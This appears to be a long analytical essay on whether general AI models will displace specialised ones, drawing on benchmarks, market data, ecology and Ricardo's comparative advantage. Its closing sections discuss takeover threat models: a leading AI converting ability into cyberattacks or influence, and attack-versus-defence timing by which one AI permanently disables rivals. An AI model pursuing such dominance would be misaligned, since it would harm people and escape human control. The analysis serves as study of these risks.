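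Most of the agents lost between 10 and 30 percent of their average score in the general setting. Losses ranged from 7.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some scores on individual tests fell much further. GPT-5 dropped from 60 to 32 on a test of customer service, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 61.3 to 24.0 on a test of mathematical reasoning over long documents. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably help, since scores tended to rise at first and then level off or fall.

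A few scores went up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16.2 to 23.1 on a hard web-search test, and DeepSeek-R1 from 29.2 to 43.1 on an easier one. Li and colleagues found that agents had borrowed tools from other domains. In one search task, an agent with only web search found a sketchy description of an AI model after six rounds of queries. With the full pool of tools, it noticed one for searching a catalogue of models and used it to get the complete record.

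The parameters didn't change between the settings, so these losses can't come from interference during training. They come from a cluttered working environment, and they resemble the mistakes in choosing where to live that decided some outcomes in the model of Egas and colleagues. A hospital can avoid them by giving a general model only the hospital's tools, which creates a specialised product with a general model inside. The ten models date from 2025, and the spread between 7 and 31 percent suggests that developers can train models to choose much better.

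### What a win can show about trade-offs

A large enough budget can hide a trade-off in these contests, as it can in benchmark scores. Suppose that a system's performance on a task rises with k × B, where B is its budget and k is how far each unit of the budget goes on that task. If k is lower for generalists, there is a trade-off. A generalist (G) beats a specialist (S) when

k_G / k_S > B_S / B_G.

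GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on finance with about a hundred times the training budget, which shows only that each unit of its compute was more than a hundredth as effective on finance as a unit of BloombergGPT's. Generality could have made GPT-4 far less efficient on finance, or no less efficient at all. The general Llama model beat UltraMedical with the same number of parameters, so it was more effective for its size. The difference seems to come from clumsy fine-tuning, though, so a better medical version might reverse the result.

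A specialist's win on a smaller budget should be stronger evidence of a trade-off. NVIDIA's contest version of Nano beat the general Ultra on the IOI while using 3 billion parameters per token instead of 55 billion. By the same formula, Ultra achieved less than an eighteenth as much per unit of computation. This still doesn't prove a trade-off, because Nano had trained on 1.2 million solutions that Ultra had never seen, and the result doesn't show that learning from them would have made Ultra worse at anything else. All three of NVIDIA's tests were in programming, so they don't measure what Nano lost in other subjects. To test for a trade-off, NVIDIA would have to give both models the same solutions, keep up Ultra's training in everything else, and see whether Ultra still fell short for its size.

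Comparisons are also skewed towards the fields where developers of general models have worked hardest. Olympiads and programming competitions have answers that a machine or a panel can mark, which makes them convenient for comparing systems and easy to train on with reinforcement learning. Nobody has put the same effort into making a general model forecast the weather, so a specialist's lead there may reflect a limit of general models or just a lack of competition.

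Tracking a gap over time can show whether it comes from neglect or from a constraint, which a single contest can't. If general developers have neglected a task, the gap should close once they start to care about it, without their models getting worse elsewhere. This happened in contest programming between o1-ioi and o3. A constraint should instead keep the gap open at a fixed budget, or cause a new one in another subject as soon as the first closes. Counting is now a good test case because the failures are public, easy to measure and embarrassing enough that every developer has a reason to fix them.

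## Price, size and the market for specialised models

A general model that matches a specialist's answers can still lose customers if each answer costs ten times as much. A trade-off between breadth and price might therefore remain even if the one between breadth and ability disappears. A narrow model can be small and cheap to run, but its developer has to recover the cost of building it from the customers of a single niche.

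### Why small models are cheap

A model with 7 billion parameters does about a tenth as many calculations per token as one with 70 billion. It is also faster, because a chip has to read the parameters from memory for each token it generates. If each parameter takes one byte, a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 140 tokens a second with the smaller model and 14 with the larger.

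In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that small models should do most of the work in AI agents. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, as most models below 10 billion parameters did in 2025. An agent repeatedly sends its model the same few kinds of request, often in a strict format, so most of what a large general model can do goes unused. Citing other work, they say that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

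The paper also describes how a company could switch its agent from a large model to small ones. The company records the requests its agent sends to the large model, along with the answers, and removes private information. It then sorts the requests into recurring tasks and chooses a small model for each. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough to fine-tune a small model. The company can also distil the large model into each small one on that model's task alone.

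Nvidia has an interest in this argument. The paper gives an Nvidia address for replies, and it draws on Nvidia's small models and its software for running them. Nvidia also sells the chips that large models run on, so it stands to gain whether customers choose small or large models. Belcak and colleagues state that the views are their own.

There is some independent support. One of their examples is a Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Nvidia's contest version of Nano, described earlier, is a more recent case, since it beat the general Ultra on olympiad problems with about an eighteenth of the calculations per token. (If Nano needed 18 times as many tokens to reach an answer, it would save nothing.)

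However, the saving comes from the model's size, and a small model can also be general. Specialising saves money only if it lets a smaller model do the job. In the distillation experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, one general student nearly matched specialists its own size. Many customers would accept slightly worse performance to avoid maintaining a separate model for each task. A mixture-of-experts design, such as DeepSeek-V4's, also makes a large general model cheaper to run, though it doesn't reduce the memory the model needs.

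Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that large general models are cheaper to run because their chips are kept busier. A chip can read a model's parameters once and use them for many customers' requests at once, but a specialist model may not have enough customers to fill these batches. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per answer as a large one when both models' chips are fully busy. If the small model's chip is busy only 5 percent of the time while the large model's stays fully busy, their answers cost the same. Belcak and colleagues reply that better scheduling software lets many models share the same chips, but concede that "the jury is still out".

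### Routing requests by difficulty

A company can use models of different sizes for different requests. A router can estimate how hard each request is and send it to the cheapest model that should handle it well. Alternatively, the company can try a small model first, check the answer, and use a large model only if the check fails. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and reserving large ones for work such as complicated reasoning and safety-critical judgements.

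Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and gets 80 percent of requests right, while a large one costs 20 units and gets them all right. Trying the small model first and sending its mistakes to the large one costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units on average, a quarter of the cost of always using the large model. This assumes a check that catches every mistake. If the check misses a quarter of them, the average cost falls to 4 units, but 5 percent of requests get a wrong answer. If each wrong answer does 320 units of damage, the expected damage is 16 units per request, which cancels the saving. Routing should therefore work best where mistakes do little damage or are easy to detect, as with code that can be tested.

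General models can divide the market by the difficulty of the task rather than by subject. A cheap model and an expensive one can both keep customers because neither is better on both price and quality. This partitioning is an exception to step 4 of the argument if the trade-off between price and quality lasts. However, it may not create many niches, and one company can fill several by selling its model in several sizes.

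### Falling prices

General models are quickly getting cheaper. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lowest price at which a customer could buy a given score on an index of benchmarks. The price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years. At that rate, if a specialist's running costs stayed the same, an equally good general model would erase a 10-fold cost advantage in eight months and a 30-fold one in about a year.

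Better chips and software make small specialist models cheaper too, so the ratio between generalist and specialist prices may persist while the saving in dollars shrinks. A company that makes a million requests a month to a generalist at 1 cent each would save $9,500 a month by switching to a specialist at a twentieth of the price, and would recover a $50,000 development cost in just over five months. If both prices fell a hundredfold, it would save only $95 a month, and recovering the same development cost would take about 44 years.

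Heavier use can restore the saving from a specialist. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models companies that respond to cheaper tokens by designing agents that use far more of them, with longer reasoning and more tools. The data in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) are consistent with this. Requests in which a model calls a tool accounted for almost no tokens in 2024 but about half by April 2026. If the company in the example also made a hundred times as many requests, its specialist would be worth building again.

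Customers have also used lower prices to move up to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average list price of the tokens people used stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million answer tokens. Borri and colleagues, who could see actual payments, found that the price paid per token fell by about 30 percent over the same period and by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. By either measure, the average price fell far less than the price of a fixed level of ability, which dropped a thousandfold.

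### Recovering the cost of development

In the ecological example, a generalist starved out more efficient specialists by eating their food. In a market, specialists can instead drive out the generalist. A hospital can give its whole radiology contract to the best supplier, so a generalist that is second best at every task could lose every customer.

But a specialist has to recover its development cost from one niche. Suppose it costs 12 to develop and customers in its niche will pay a total of 10 over the product's lifetime. Nobody will build it, even if it would be the best product available. A generalist that costs 60 and serves 20 such niches needs only 3 from each to break even. It could lose 14 of the niches to specialists and still recover its cost.

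Revenue of 15 from the niche, instead of 10, would cover the specialist's development cost of 12, but the specialist still has to compete on price. If customers value its answers at 15 and the generalist's at 13, they will pay at most 2 more for the specialist. If the generalist charges 3, the specialist can charge at most 5 and loses 7, ignoring running costs. It recovers its development cost only if the generalist charges 10 or more. Being the best in a niche, which step 1 requires, is therefore not enough when development is expensive. If the generalist's owner is willing to cut its price almost to zero, the specialist's advantage has to be worth more to customers than the specialist cost to develop.

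The owner of a general model may make more profit by leaving radiology to a specialist than by cutting the model's price to compete. Companies usually publish one price per token for everybody, so a cut aimed at radiologists would also reduce what lawyers pay.

A specialist's earnings also depend on how long its lead lasts. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that developers usually stay only a few months at the frontier of price and quality, where no rival offers a better combination of the two. If a niche is worth 30 a year and the specialist's lead lasts four months, the specialist earns 10, which again is less than 12. Zhang and Zhang describe a related danger, which they call the "Wrapper Trap", for companies that build specialised products on top of general models. As the general model improves, it can do more of what customers were paying those companies for.

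Fine-tuning makes specialists far cheaper to develop. If adapting an existing model costs 0.5 instead of 12, an advantage worth 2 more than covers the cost. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face of more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models published by August 2026. The count covers published models, not sales, so many may have few users or none. Still, it suggests that cheap fine-tuning can produce a great many specialists from a single family of general models.

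Xu and colleagues' theory also shows why customers can stay with a model after a rival catches up. A company that adapts a model for its own product learns where that model fails and how to correct it. Some of this knowledge applies only to that model, so switching means learning again. A hospital might therefore keep an adapted model that is now slightly worse than the alternatives. To an outsider, the model would seem to have a niche, although it is no longer the best at anything.

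### What customers choose

Much of the public evidence about which models people use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. It handled about 2 percent of the world's model usage in spring 2026, and its customers are disproportionately software developers and start-ups.

Demirer and colleagues divided its traffic into twelve kinds of work and found that no model led in all of them. They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Many kinds of work, including programming and health, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. The score for all work together was much lower. Niche partitioning would produce this pattern. For example, if one model did all the legal work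 and another did an equal amount of radiology work, each field would score 10,000 and the whole market would score 5,000.

Much of the division of work among models seems to be based on price. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index and those used for translation averaged 0.32, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for help with search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. Translators seem to need a cheap model that is good enough more than one that is especially good at languages. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve kinds of work, so one maker's general models can lead in many fields at once.

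The clearest success for a narrower product was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a quick, cheap model for programming. After its release in August 2025, it overtook Anthropic's models as the most used for programming. But xAI gave it away for a time, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether such a model could pay for itself. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, leaves xAI out of its comparison of programming models because of this free access. Among the remaining companies, Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the spending on programming for most of the period.

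Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenRouter's records don't include small models that people run on their own machines, so total use of small models could still be growing. The finding therefore may not contradict the prediction of Belcak and colleagues, although it seems to.

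Open-weight models have a niche in role-play, which made up more than half of their tokens. One reason is that they often have fewer content restrictions. The owner of a closed model could relax its restrictions without making the model worse at law or programming, but might lose other customers. A bank, for example, may not want to buy from a company known for adult fiction. Better training couldn't remove that trade-off, because it would come from the company's reputation rather than the model's abilities.

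The argument that a second-best generalist could lose every task depends on buyers choosing a supplier separately for each task, which most don't seem to do. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft Azure records that slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others put over 90 percent of their use into one model. Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of data, a slightly smaller share than in January 2025.

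An application often does one job, so different models could divide the market, with one used in a legal product and another in a medical product. But a firm that wants one model for contracts, accounts and email will choose the one with the best overall performance for the price. A generalist can win that customer without being best at any of the three tasks, much as the generalist in the ecological example won by using both resources.

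### Whether the differences last

A model might lead in some kind of work only because its maker released it most recently. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of the traffic, and none of them had existed the previous February.

Makers last much longer than their models. The table shows figures from Borri and colleagues, based on customer spending between January 2024 and April 2026. The first row covers the last 90 days of that period, and the other two use the concentration index.

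| | Individual models | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten still there after 12 weeks | 35% | 80% |
| Concentration at the start | 976 | 1,996 |
| Concentration at the end | 959 | 3,436 |

Spending has become more concentrated among a few makers, even though customers keep changing models. Token counts show the opposite trend, with concentration among makers falling from 1,509 to 1,117, because cheap models process a lot of text for little money. In one week of April 2026, open-weight models processed 48 percent of the tokens but received 15 percent of the spending. Closed models therefore cost about five times as much per token on average.

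A maker could stay in the top ten by being slightly behind at everything and slightly cheaper, so survival alone doesn't show that makers have different niches. Where a new model's customers come from is better evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took customers almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. If these models had differed only in quality, the new one should have taken customers from every rival. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced 3.7 in a similar way. Some of this may be due to habit or the effort of switching companies, since moving between two versions from the same company is easy.

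Anthropic's long lead in programming is the best candidate for a lasting niche in these data, since it held through several generations of models. Epoch AI's finding, discussed earlier, that Claude models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics suggested a possible trade-off. But according to Liu's notes on AI in mathematical research, by November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Being good at programming therefore did not make Claude permanently weak at mathematics. The programming lead had begun to shrink by late 2025, when Anthropic's share of spending fell below 60 percent and OpenAI's had grown from about 2 to 8 percent in a few months.

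According to the OECD, the number of developers at the frontier of price and quality rose from two to eight in three years. Such a frontier appears whenever inferior competitors drop out, as in Fox's shotgun example, so eight developers on it don't necessarily occupy eight niches. The short stays on the frontier suggest that new releases keep moving it, and that developers don't each hold a place the others can't reach.

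Entering a market early can help a model, as can being the newest release. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which ten users asked factual questions of competing models. Each user came to prefer models that had answered correctly, with some random exploration. Alibaba's Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven models, was present from the start in one run and arrived halfway through in another. All seven models were available in the second half of both runs, but Qwen3 received 57.8 percent of the questions when it was present from the start and 36.0 percent when it arrived late.

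These results come from one run of each kind with only ten users, so chance may explain part of the difference. Every question tested factual knowledge, so the simulation had no niches to divide, yet the least accurate models each kept a few percent of the questions. Small persistent shares in a real market could likewise come from users trying different models.

### Learners that divide the work

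The experiment in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* is closer to character displacement, because its competitors start identical and then diverge. Eight learners make predictions in six fields, including weather and cryptocurrency prices. Each field has several "regimes", such as rising or falling markets. In every round, each learner picks one of five prediction methods, and only the winner learns from the result. After 500 rounds, different learners tend to win in different regimes.

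The paper measures this with an index that is 0 when a learner's preferences are spread evenly over the regimes and 1 when they all fall on one. In the main version, a learner receives a bonus in its preferred regime, and the average index is 0.747. Without the bonus it is 0.329, so more than half of the main result depends on the bonus. Learners that choose methods at random average 0.127. With four regimes, an index of 0.329 corresponds to putting about 70 percent of the preference on one and 10 percent on each of the others.

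A learner's preferences must add up to 1. If it starts with 0.25 for each of four regimes and wins in a rising market, that preference rises to 0.333 and the others fall to 0.222. With the bonus, this rule creates a trade-off, because a learner that gains an advantage in one regime loses some of its advantage in the others. Without the bonus, the preferences don't affect who wins and only record where a learner has been winning, so the fixed sum affects only how specialisation is measured. A learner that became better in every regime at once would show no specialisation.

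A learner keeps separate estimates of how well each method works in each regime, so learning about rising markets doesn't erase what it has learned about falling ones. Nothing therefore prevents one learner from becoming the best in every regime. Learners diverge without the bonus because the rules prevent losers from learning. A learner that happens to win early in rising markets gets more practice there, wins more often, and pulls further ahead. The medium ground finches instead diverged because a large beak was worse for eating small seeds, however much practice a bird had.

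The experimenter built a trade-off into the methods, so that none is best in every regime. For cryptocurrency, the method based on long-term momentum scores 0.90 in rising markets and 0.30 in flat ones, and these scores are reversed for the method based on a return to the average. But a learner has access to the current regime, so it can switch methods. If the four regimes are equally common, a learner that always switches to the best method averages 0.825. This is 32 percent more than the 0.625 average of the best single method, and it requires no division of labour.

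The paper reports that its diverse populations did 26.5 percent better than uniform ones on average, and 41.6 percent better for cryptocurrency, but every learner in the uniform populations had to use the same single method throughout. The paper acknowledges that it did not test a learner that switches perfectly, the equivalent of a superspecies. Adding one to the eight would be a simple way to find out whether the specialists could survive it. Only winners learn, so the others might win too rarely to become good at anything.

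## Comparative advantage and the ownership of specialised models

An AI model that beats every rival at every task still can't do all the world's work if its owner has a limited number of chips. A chip working on mathematical proofs can't read scans at the same time, so a weaker model might read them. This challenges step 1 of the argument, that a competitor keeps a niche only if it outperforms the others there. The objection rests on comparative advantage, a principle economists developed to explain trade between countries.

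### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo gave the best-known example in *On Foreign Trade* (1817). A given quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a given quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour for each.

Comparative advantage depends on what a producer gives up. The 90 men who make a unit of cloth in Portugal could have made 1.125 units of wine instead. In England, the 100 men who make a unit of cloth could have made only 0.83 units of wine. England therefore gives up less wine for each unit of cloth than Portugal does, so England has the comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal has it in wine.

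Suppose each country wants one unit of each good. If both countries make everything at home, they need 390 men. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine and they trade one unit of cloth for one unit of wine, they need 360. England saves 20 men and Portugal saves 10, so the weaker producer keeps producing and both countries gain.

Ricardo's argument assumes that capital and labour don't move freely between countries, a condition that people quote less often. He thought that capital moved easily from London to Yorkshire in search of profit, but that most owners would not send theirs abroad because they distrusted foreign governments and were attached to home. If capital and labour did move freely, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. That would take only 340 men. Comparative advantage protects a weaker producer only while a stronger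 one can't take over the weaker producer's resources.

### Microbes that trade

Some microbes exchange metabolites, the substances that cells make and use in their chemistry. *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* applies Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to these exchanges. Two species can both gain from trading two metabolites if they differ in how well they make one relative to the other, even if one species is better at making both.

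*Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade* reaches the same result for two types of cell, but only if their shares of the population stay fixed. Once the cells can reproduce, a type that is better at making both metabolites always grows faster, and the other goes extinct. Trade may help both types and still leave the weaker one growing more slowly. For example, if trade raises the weaker type's growth from 2 to 4 percent an hour and the stronger type's from 5 to 6, the weaker type still disappears from a container with limited room.

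Niche partitioning among animals requires absolute advantage because a superspecies is not limited to a fixed population. Portugal in Ricardo's example has a fixed number of workers, so each one who makes cloth is one fewer making wine. A bird that is best at eating both large and small seeds might ignore the small ones while large ones are plentiful, but its population will grow until the large ones run short, and then it will eat the small ones too.

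Trade lasts in nature between partners that don't compete for the same things. According to *Biological trade and markets*, it is most likely between species that help each other, because species usually differ both in what they need and in what they can supply. Bees don't compete with plants for sunlight, for example, so a plant can keep trading nectar for pollination however numerous the bees become.

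### Two models and a limited supply of compute

A specialist model can have a comparative advantage in a task even if a generalist is better at it. Suppose that with one unit of compute a generalist can produce 10 proofs or 10 diagnoses, and a specialist can produce 2 proofs or 6 diagnoses. The generalist has the absolute advantage in both. But the generalist gives up one proof for each diagnosis, while the specialist gives up only a third of a proof, so the specialist has the comparative advantage in diagnosis.

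The table shows what 100 units of compute can produce if customers want exactly 300 diagnoses and as many proofs as possible.

| Arrangement | Units for the generalist | Units for the specialist | Diagnoses | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist does everything | 100 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Specialist diagnoses, generalist proves | 50 | 50 | 300 | 500 |
| Generalist does both, specialist proves | 50 | 50 | 300 | 300 |

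If both models can run on the same chips, the specialist goes unused. Each unit of compute produces 10 diagnoses with the generalist and 6 with the specialist, so any owner who wants more output will move all of it to the generalist. This is Ricardo's case in which English capital can move to Portugal.

Now suppose the generalist has only 50 units and can't run on the other 50. The best arrangement is then for the specialist to do all the diagnoses, even though the generalist would be better at them, because using the generalist for diagnosis would mean 200 fewer proofs.

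The specialist's income in this case may still be low. If a proof sells for $1, the generalist earns $10 per unit from proofs, so its owner won't offer diagnoses for less than $1 each. That limits the specialist to $6 per unit. If electricity and maintenance cost $7 per unit, the specialist shuts down despite its comparative advantage. The first case can also return if electricity is scarce and both kinds of hardware need the same amount, because the generalist's owner can outbid the specialist's owner for electricity.

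Phones, cameras and robot arm controllers don't have enough memory to run a general model with a trillion parameters. But chip factories can often choose whether to make parts for small devices or for data centres, so this limit protects specialists most where the customer needs a small device anyway. The generalist's maker could also train a small model for that device, in which case specialised models would still have a niche but would no longer have an independent owner.

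### The debate about human workers

Economists have mostly discussed this question by treating people as the specialists and asking whether they could keep well-paid work if AI became better than them at everything.

Economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (first published in 2024) that people could keep well-paid jobs even when AI does them better, if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would therefore produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith adds that cheaper compute doesn't weaken this argument, because a richer society will find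 more valuable uses for AI and would give up that value by using AI for anything else.

The argument holds only if some limit applies to AI alone. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* bases this limit on the difference between human time and compute, and Smith points out that chip factories get more expensive for reasons largely unrelated to energy. Energy limits both humans and AI. Smith compares the danger to what happened to horses, which were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but the land for their stables and the labour of looking after them had become more valuable elsewhere. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy, people might be unable to afford food, so Smith favours laws limiting data centres' use of land and energy.

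Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that people would always have a comparative advantage in something and denies that this guarantees a living. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side gains enough to eat. Barnett expects land and energy to become the limiting resources in the long run, and guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. (People might still live well on dividends or government payments.)

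A further problem arises if the stronger side keeps growing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which compute can do every kind of work and its supply grows without limit. AI ends up doing all the work that growth depends on, alongside any people who still do it. If AI and people instead specialised in different work, as England and Portugal did, AI's output would keep growing while human output stayed flat, which can't be efficient if the economy needs more of both. A person's pay settles at or below the value of the compute that would replace them.

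The two-model example shows how small the weaker side's share can become. If the generalist's compute grows from 50 units to 1,000 while customers want equal numbers of proofs and diagnoses, the generalist starts doing both. The specialist still makes 300 diagnoses on its 50 units. That work would take the generalist 30 units, so it is about 3 percent of everything the two produce. If the generalist has 10,000 units, the specialist remains in use, but its share is 0.3 percent, too little to matter much to the economy.

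In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model companies that hire people and rent AI copies. In their example economy, coders and writers earn 4.15 each before AI arrives. Once AI is better than every person at both coding and writing, they earn 0.39, doing work for a small market. They take these jobs because their alternative is worth only 0.25. In a separate run where the alternative was worth 1, all twelve coders and writers lost their jobs at once when AI copies became slightly better at working together. Whether the weaker side keeps its niche can therefore depend on how little it needs, as in ecology, where R* is the lowest resource level at which a species can maintain its population.

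Even if comparative advantage protects people, it does little to protect specialised AI models. A person's time is a resource that AI can't take over, because nobody can run a general model on a human brain. But a specialised model usually runs in a data centre on chips that would run a general model just as well, so its owner can replace it with something better within minutes.

### Many models with one owner

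A specialised model can keep its niche without having an independent owner. In a market with 20 equal niches and a different best model in each, the concentration index used for market data in the previous section is 500 if 20 companies own one model each. If one company owns the same 20 models, the index is 10,000, the score of a monopoly.

A company that owns two AI models can set their prices so that they don't compete, or retire one of them, whereas competing finch species have no owner to decide which seeds each one eats. The company can also produce many specialists from a single set of weights. If each specialist changes 1 percent of a base model's parameters, storing the changes for 100 specialists takes only as much space as one more copy of the base.

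The engineer Eric Drexler expects specialised models to multiply. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he points out that developers usually increase a model's training text in proportion to its parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion or 10,000 with 5 billion. The smaller models would be much cheaper to run, and the 10,000 smallest would together have 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

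That figure overstates how much more the small models could store, because they would all have to learn some of the same things. If 4 billion of the 5 billion parameters in each model went on a common core of language and reasoning, the 10,000 models would hold about 20 times as much distinct material as the large one, rather than 100 times. Training every model from scratch would also waste compute on relearning that core. Seto and colleagues found that sixteen specialists did much worse than one shared model when each had to learn English on its own. Building the specialists from a shared base avoids this waste but requires somebody to supply the base.

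Drexler argues for many independent contributors because hospitals, universities and engineering departments know which training examples matter in their fields and how to recognise a wrong answer. Until recently they needed machine learning engineers to turn this knowledge into a model. Fine-tuning services and AI assistants are removing that need, so cardiologists, for instance, could build their own cardiology models. Large general models would then become coordinators. Drexler calls generality a speciality and gives the example of Biomni, a system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

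A world like this could have thousands of model owners. Drexler sees safety advantages, because models from different groups can check one another and people can monitor what passes between them. But he warns that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources while having few abilities itself. If thousands of hospitals and universities own specialists and almost all requests reach them through one company's coordinator, that company decides which specialists get any work.

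Other writers think the comparison with an economy is mistaken. People specialise and trade because nobody can live long enough to learn everything or copy a skill into another person's head, but AI developers can copy weights and train one model on the outputs of another. These writers expect a large model to keep absorbing whatever specialists learn, and they think trade between its parts makes no more sense than trade between the two halves of a brain. The leading general models are already among the best at nearly every task that people do with text.

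However, copying a skill is harder than copying a file. One network's weights don't work in a differently trained network, so developers have to transfer skills by further training. MiMo-V2-Flash gained only a third of its teacher's advantage in web search. Each job also involves its own documents, colleagues and history. A copy of a model that had spent a year at one hospital would know things that other copies don't, and would in effect be a specialist.

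The disagreement is over whether the knowledge that jobs require will grow faster than one model's capacity to learn it. People become competent at most jobs within about three years, which suggests that fairly little knowledge is specific to any one job. But there are many jobs, and much of an organisation's knowledge is secret. Each customer might therefore need a separate copy of the model, even if one network could in principle hold everything. One developer could still own all the copies.

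### How large one owner can grow

The model by Imas and colleagues also offers an explanation of what limits an owner's size. Output per worker first rises as a firm grows, because its members can divide the work, and later falls, because they spend more effort keeping each other informed. In their example, the best size for a firm is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c measures how well its members coordinate. People with a c of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. If c exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, and in a sufficiently large market a single giant AI firm takes over.

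Specialists make a firm more productive without making it larger. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a combined score of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores, because the formula penalises a weak skill heavily. Together they average 5 at both tasks, which gives them a combined score of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair. The pair's advantage disappears once the AI scores above 5 at both tasks, because a team's average scores for coding and writing always add up to 10, so its combined score can't exceed 5.

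So far, AI copies don't coordinate well. Imas and colleagues cite research in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because the agents worked at cross purposes or lost information when handing over work. But copies of one model share the same weights and can pass on their entire working notes, which people can't do. If these advantages eventually push c above 1, they will favour a single owner whether its copies are identical or tuned for different niches.

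### Close races and coalitions

Several owners may also last because none of them can defeat the others. Millidge thinks AI ability is unusually uniform across fields, which makes niches less likely to preserve many AIs and should make it easier for a leading AI to turn its intelligence into money, political influence or successful cyberattacks. He still leans towards expecting a world with several AIs, because of timing and alliances.

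If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader that is six months ahead has time for only one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rivals catch up. The rivals can then hold it back by forming alliances. A leader with a strength of 4 would defeat any one of three rivals that each have a strength of 2, but not all three together. In the strategy games that Millidge uses as a comparison, players tend to settle into two evenly matched alliances.

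The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (Simon Goldstein) reduce the problem to three lengths of time in *The Polarity Problem*. The first AI to become powerful enough needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival. The rival arrives after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defence. In their simplest model, the leader wins whenever

attack time < lag + defence time.

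If the lag is about 15 days, a defence takes about 3 and an attack takes about 30, the leader has roughly a 0.3 percent chance of being the only survivor, allowing for some uncertainty in each figure. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, a single survivor is almost certain. More competitors make a single survivor less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. With an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five 59 percent of the time.

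This condition doesn't involve niches, but comparative advantage affects whether the leader chooses to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that an AI whose attack fails could lose its trade with the others, and that AIs with more varied abilities would have more trade to lose. This threat is weak when one side is much larger. In the example where the generalist has 1,000 units of compute, destroying the specialist would reduce total output by only about 3 percent.

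### A simulation with separate niches

In *Godlike Causal Eventuality* (2026), the programmer ninjahawk simulated self-improving AIs and varied how much their resources overlapped. When two AIs drew on the same resources, one ended up about 265,000 times as capable as the other after 15 units of time. When their resources were completely separate, one still ended up 1,103 times as capable. From this, ninjahawk concludes that separate niches can't prevent a single AI from becoming dominant.

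The result depends on the equation for growth. An AI's capability S grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1 − β).

Growth is slower than exponential if β is positive and exponential if β is zero, in which case two AIs with equal growth rates stay in the same proportion. In the simulation, β becomes negative once capability passes a threshold, and each improvement then speeds up the next so much that capability would become infinite in a finite time.

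A simplified version with β fixed at −0.3 and no shared resources shows how this affects a small lead, with one AI starting at 1.1 and the other at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 27 | 21 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6,500 | 2,150 | 3.0 |
| 3.2 | 2.7 million | 46,000 | 58 |

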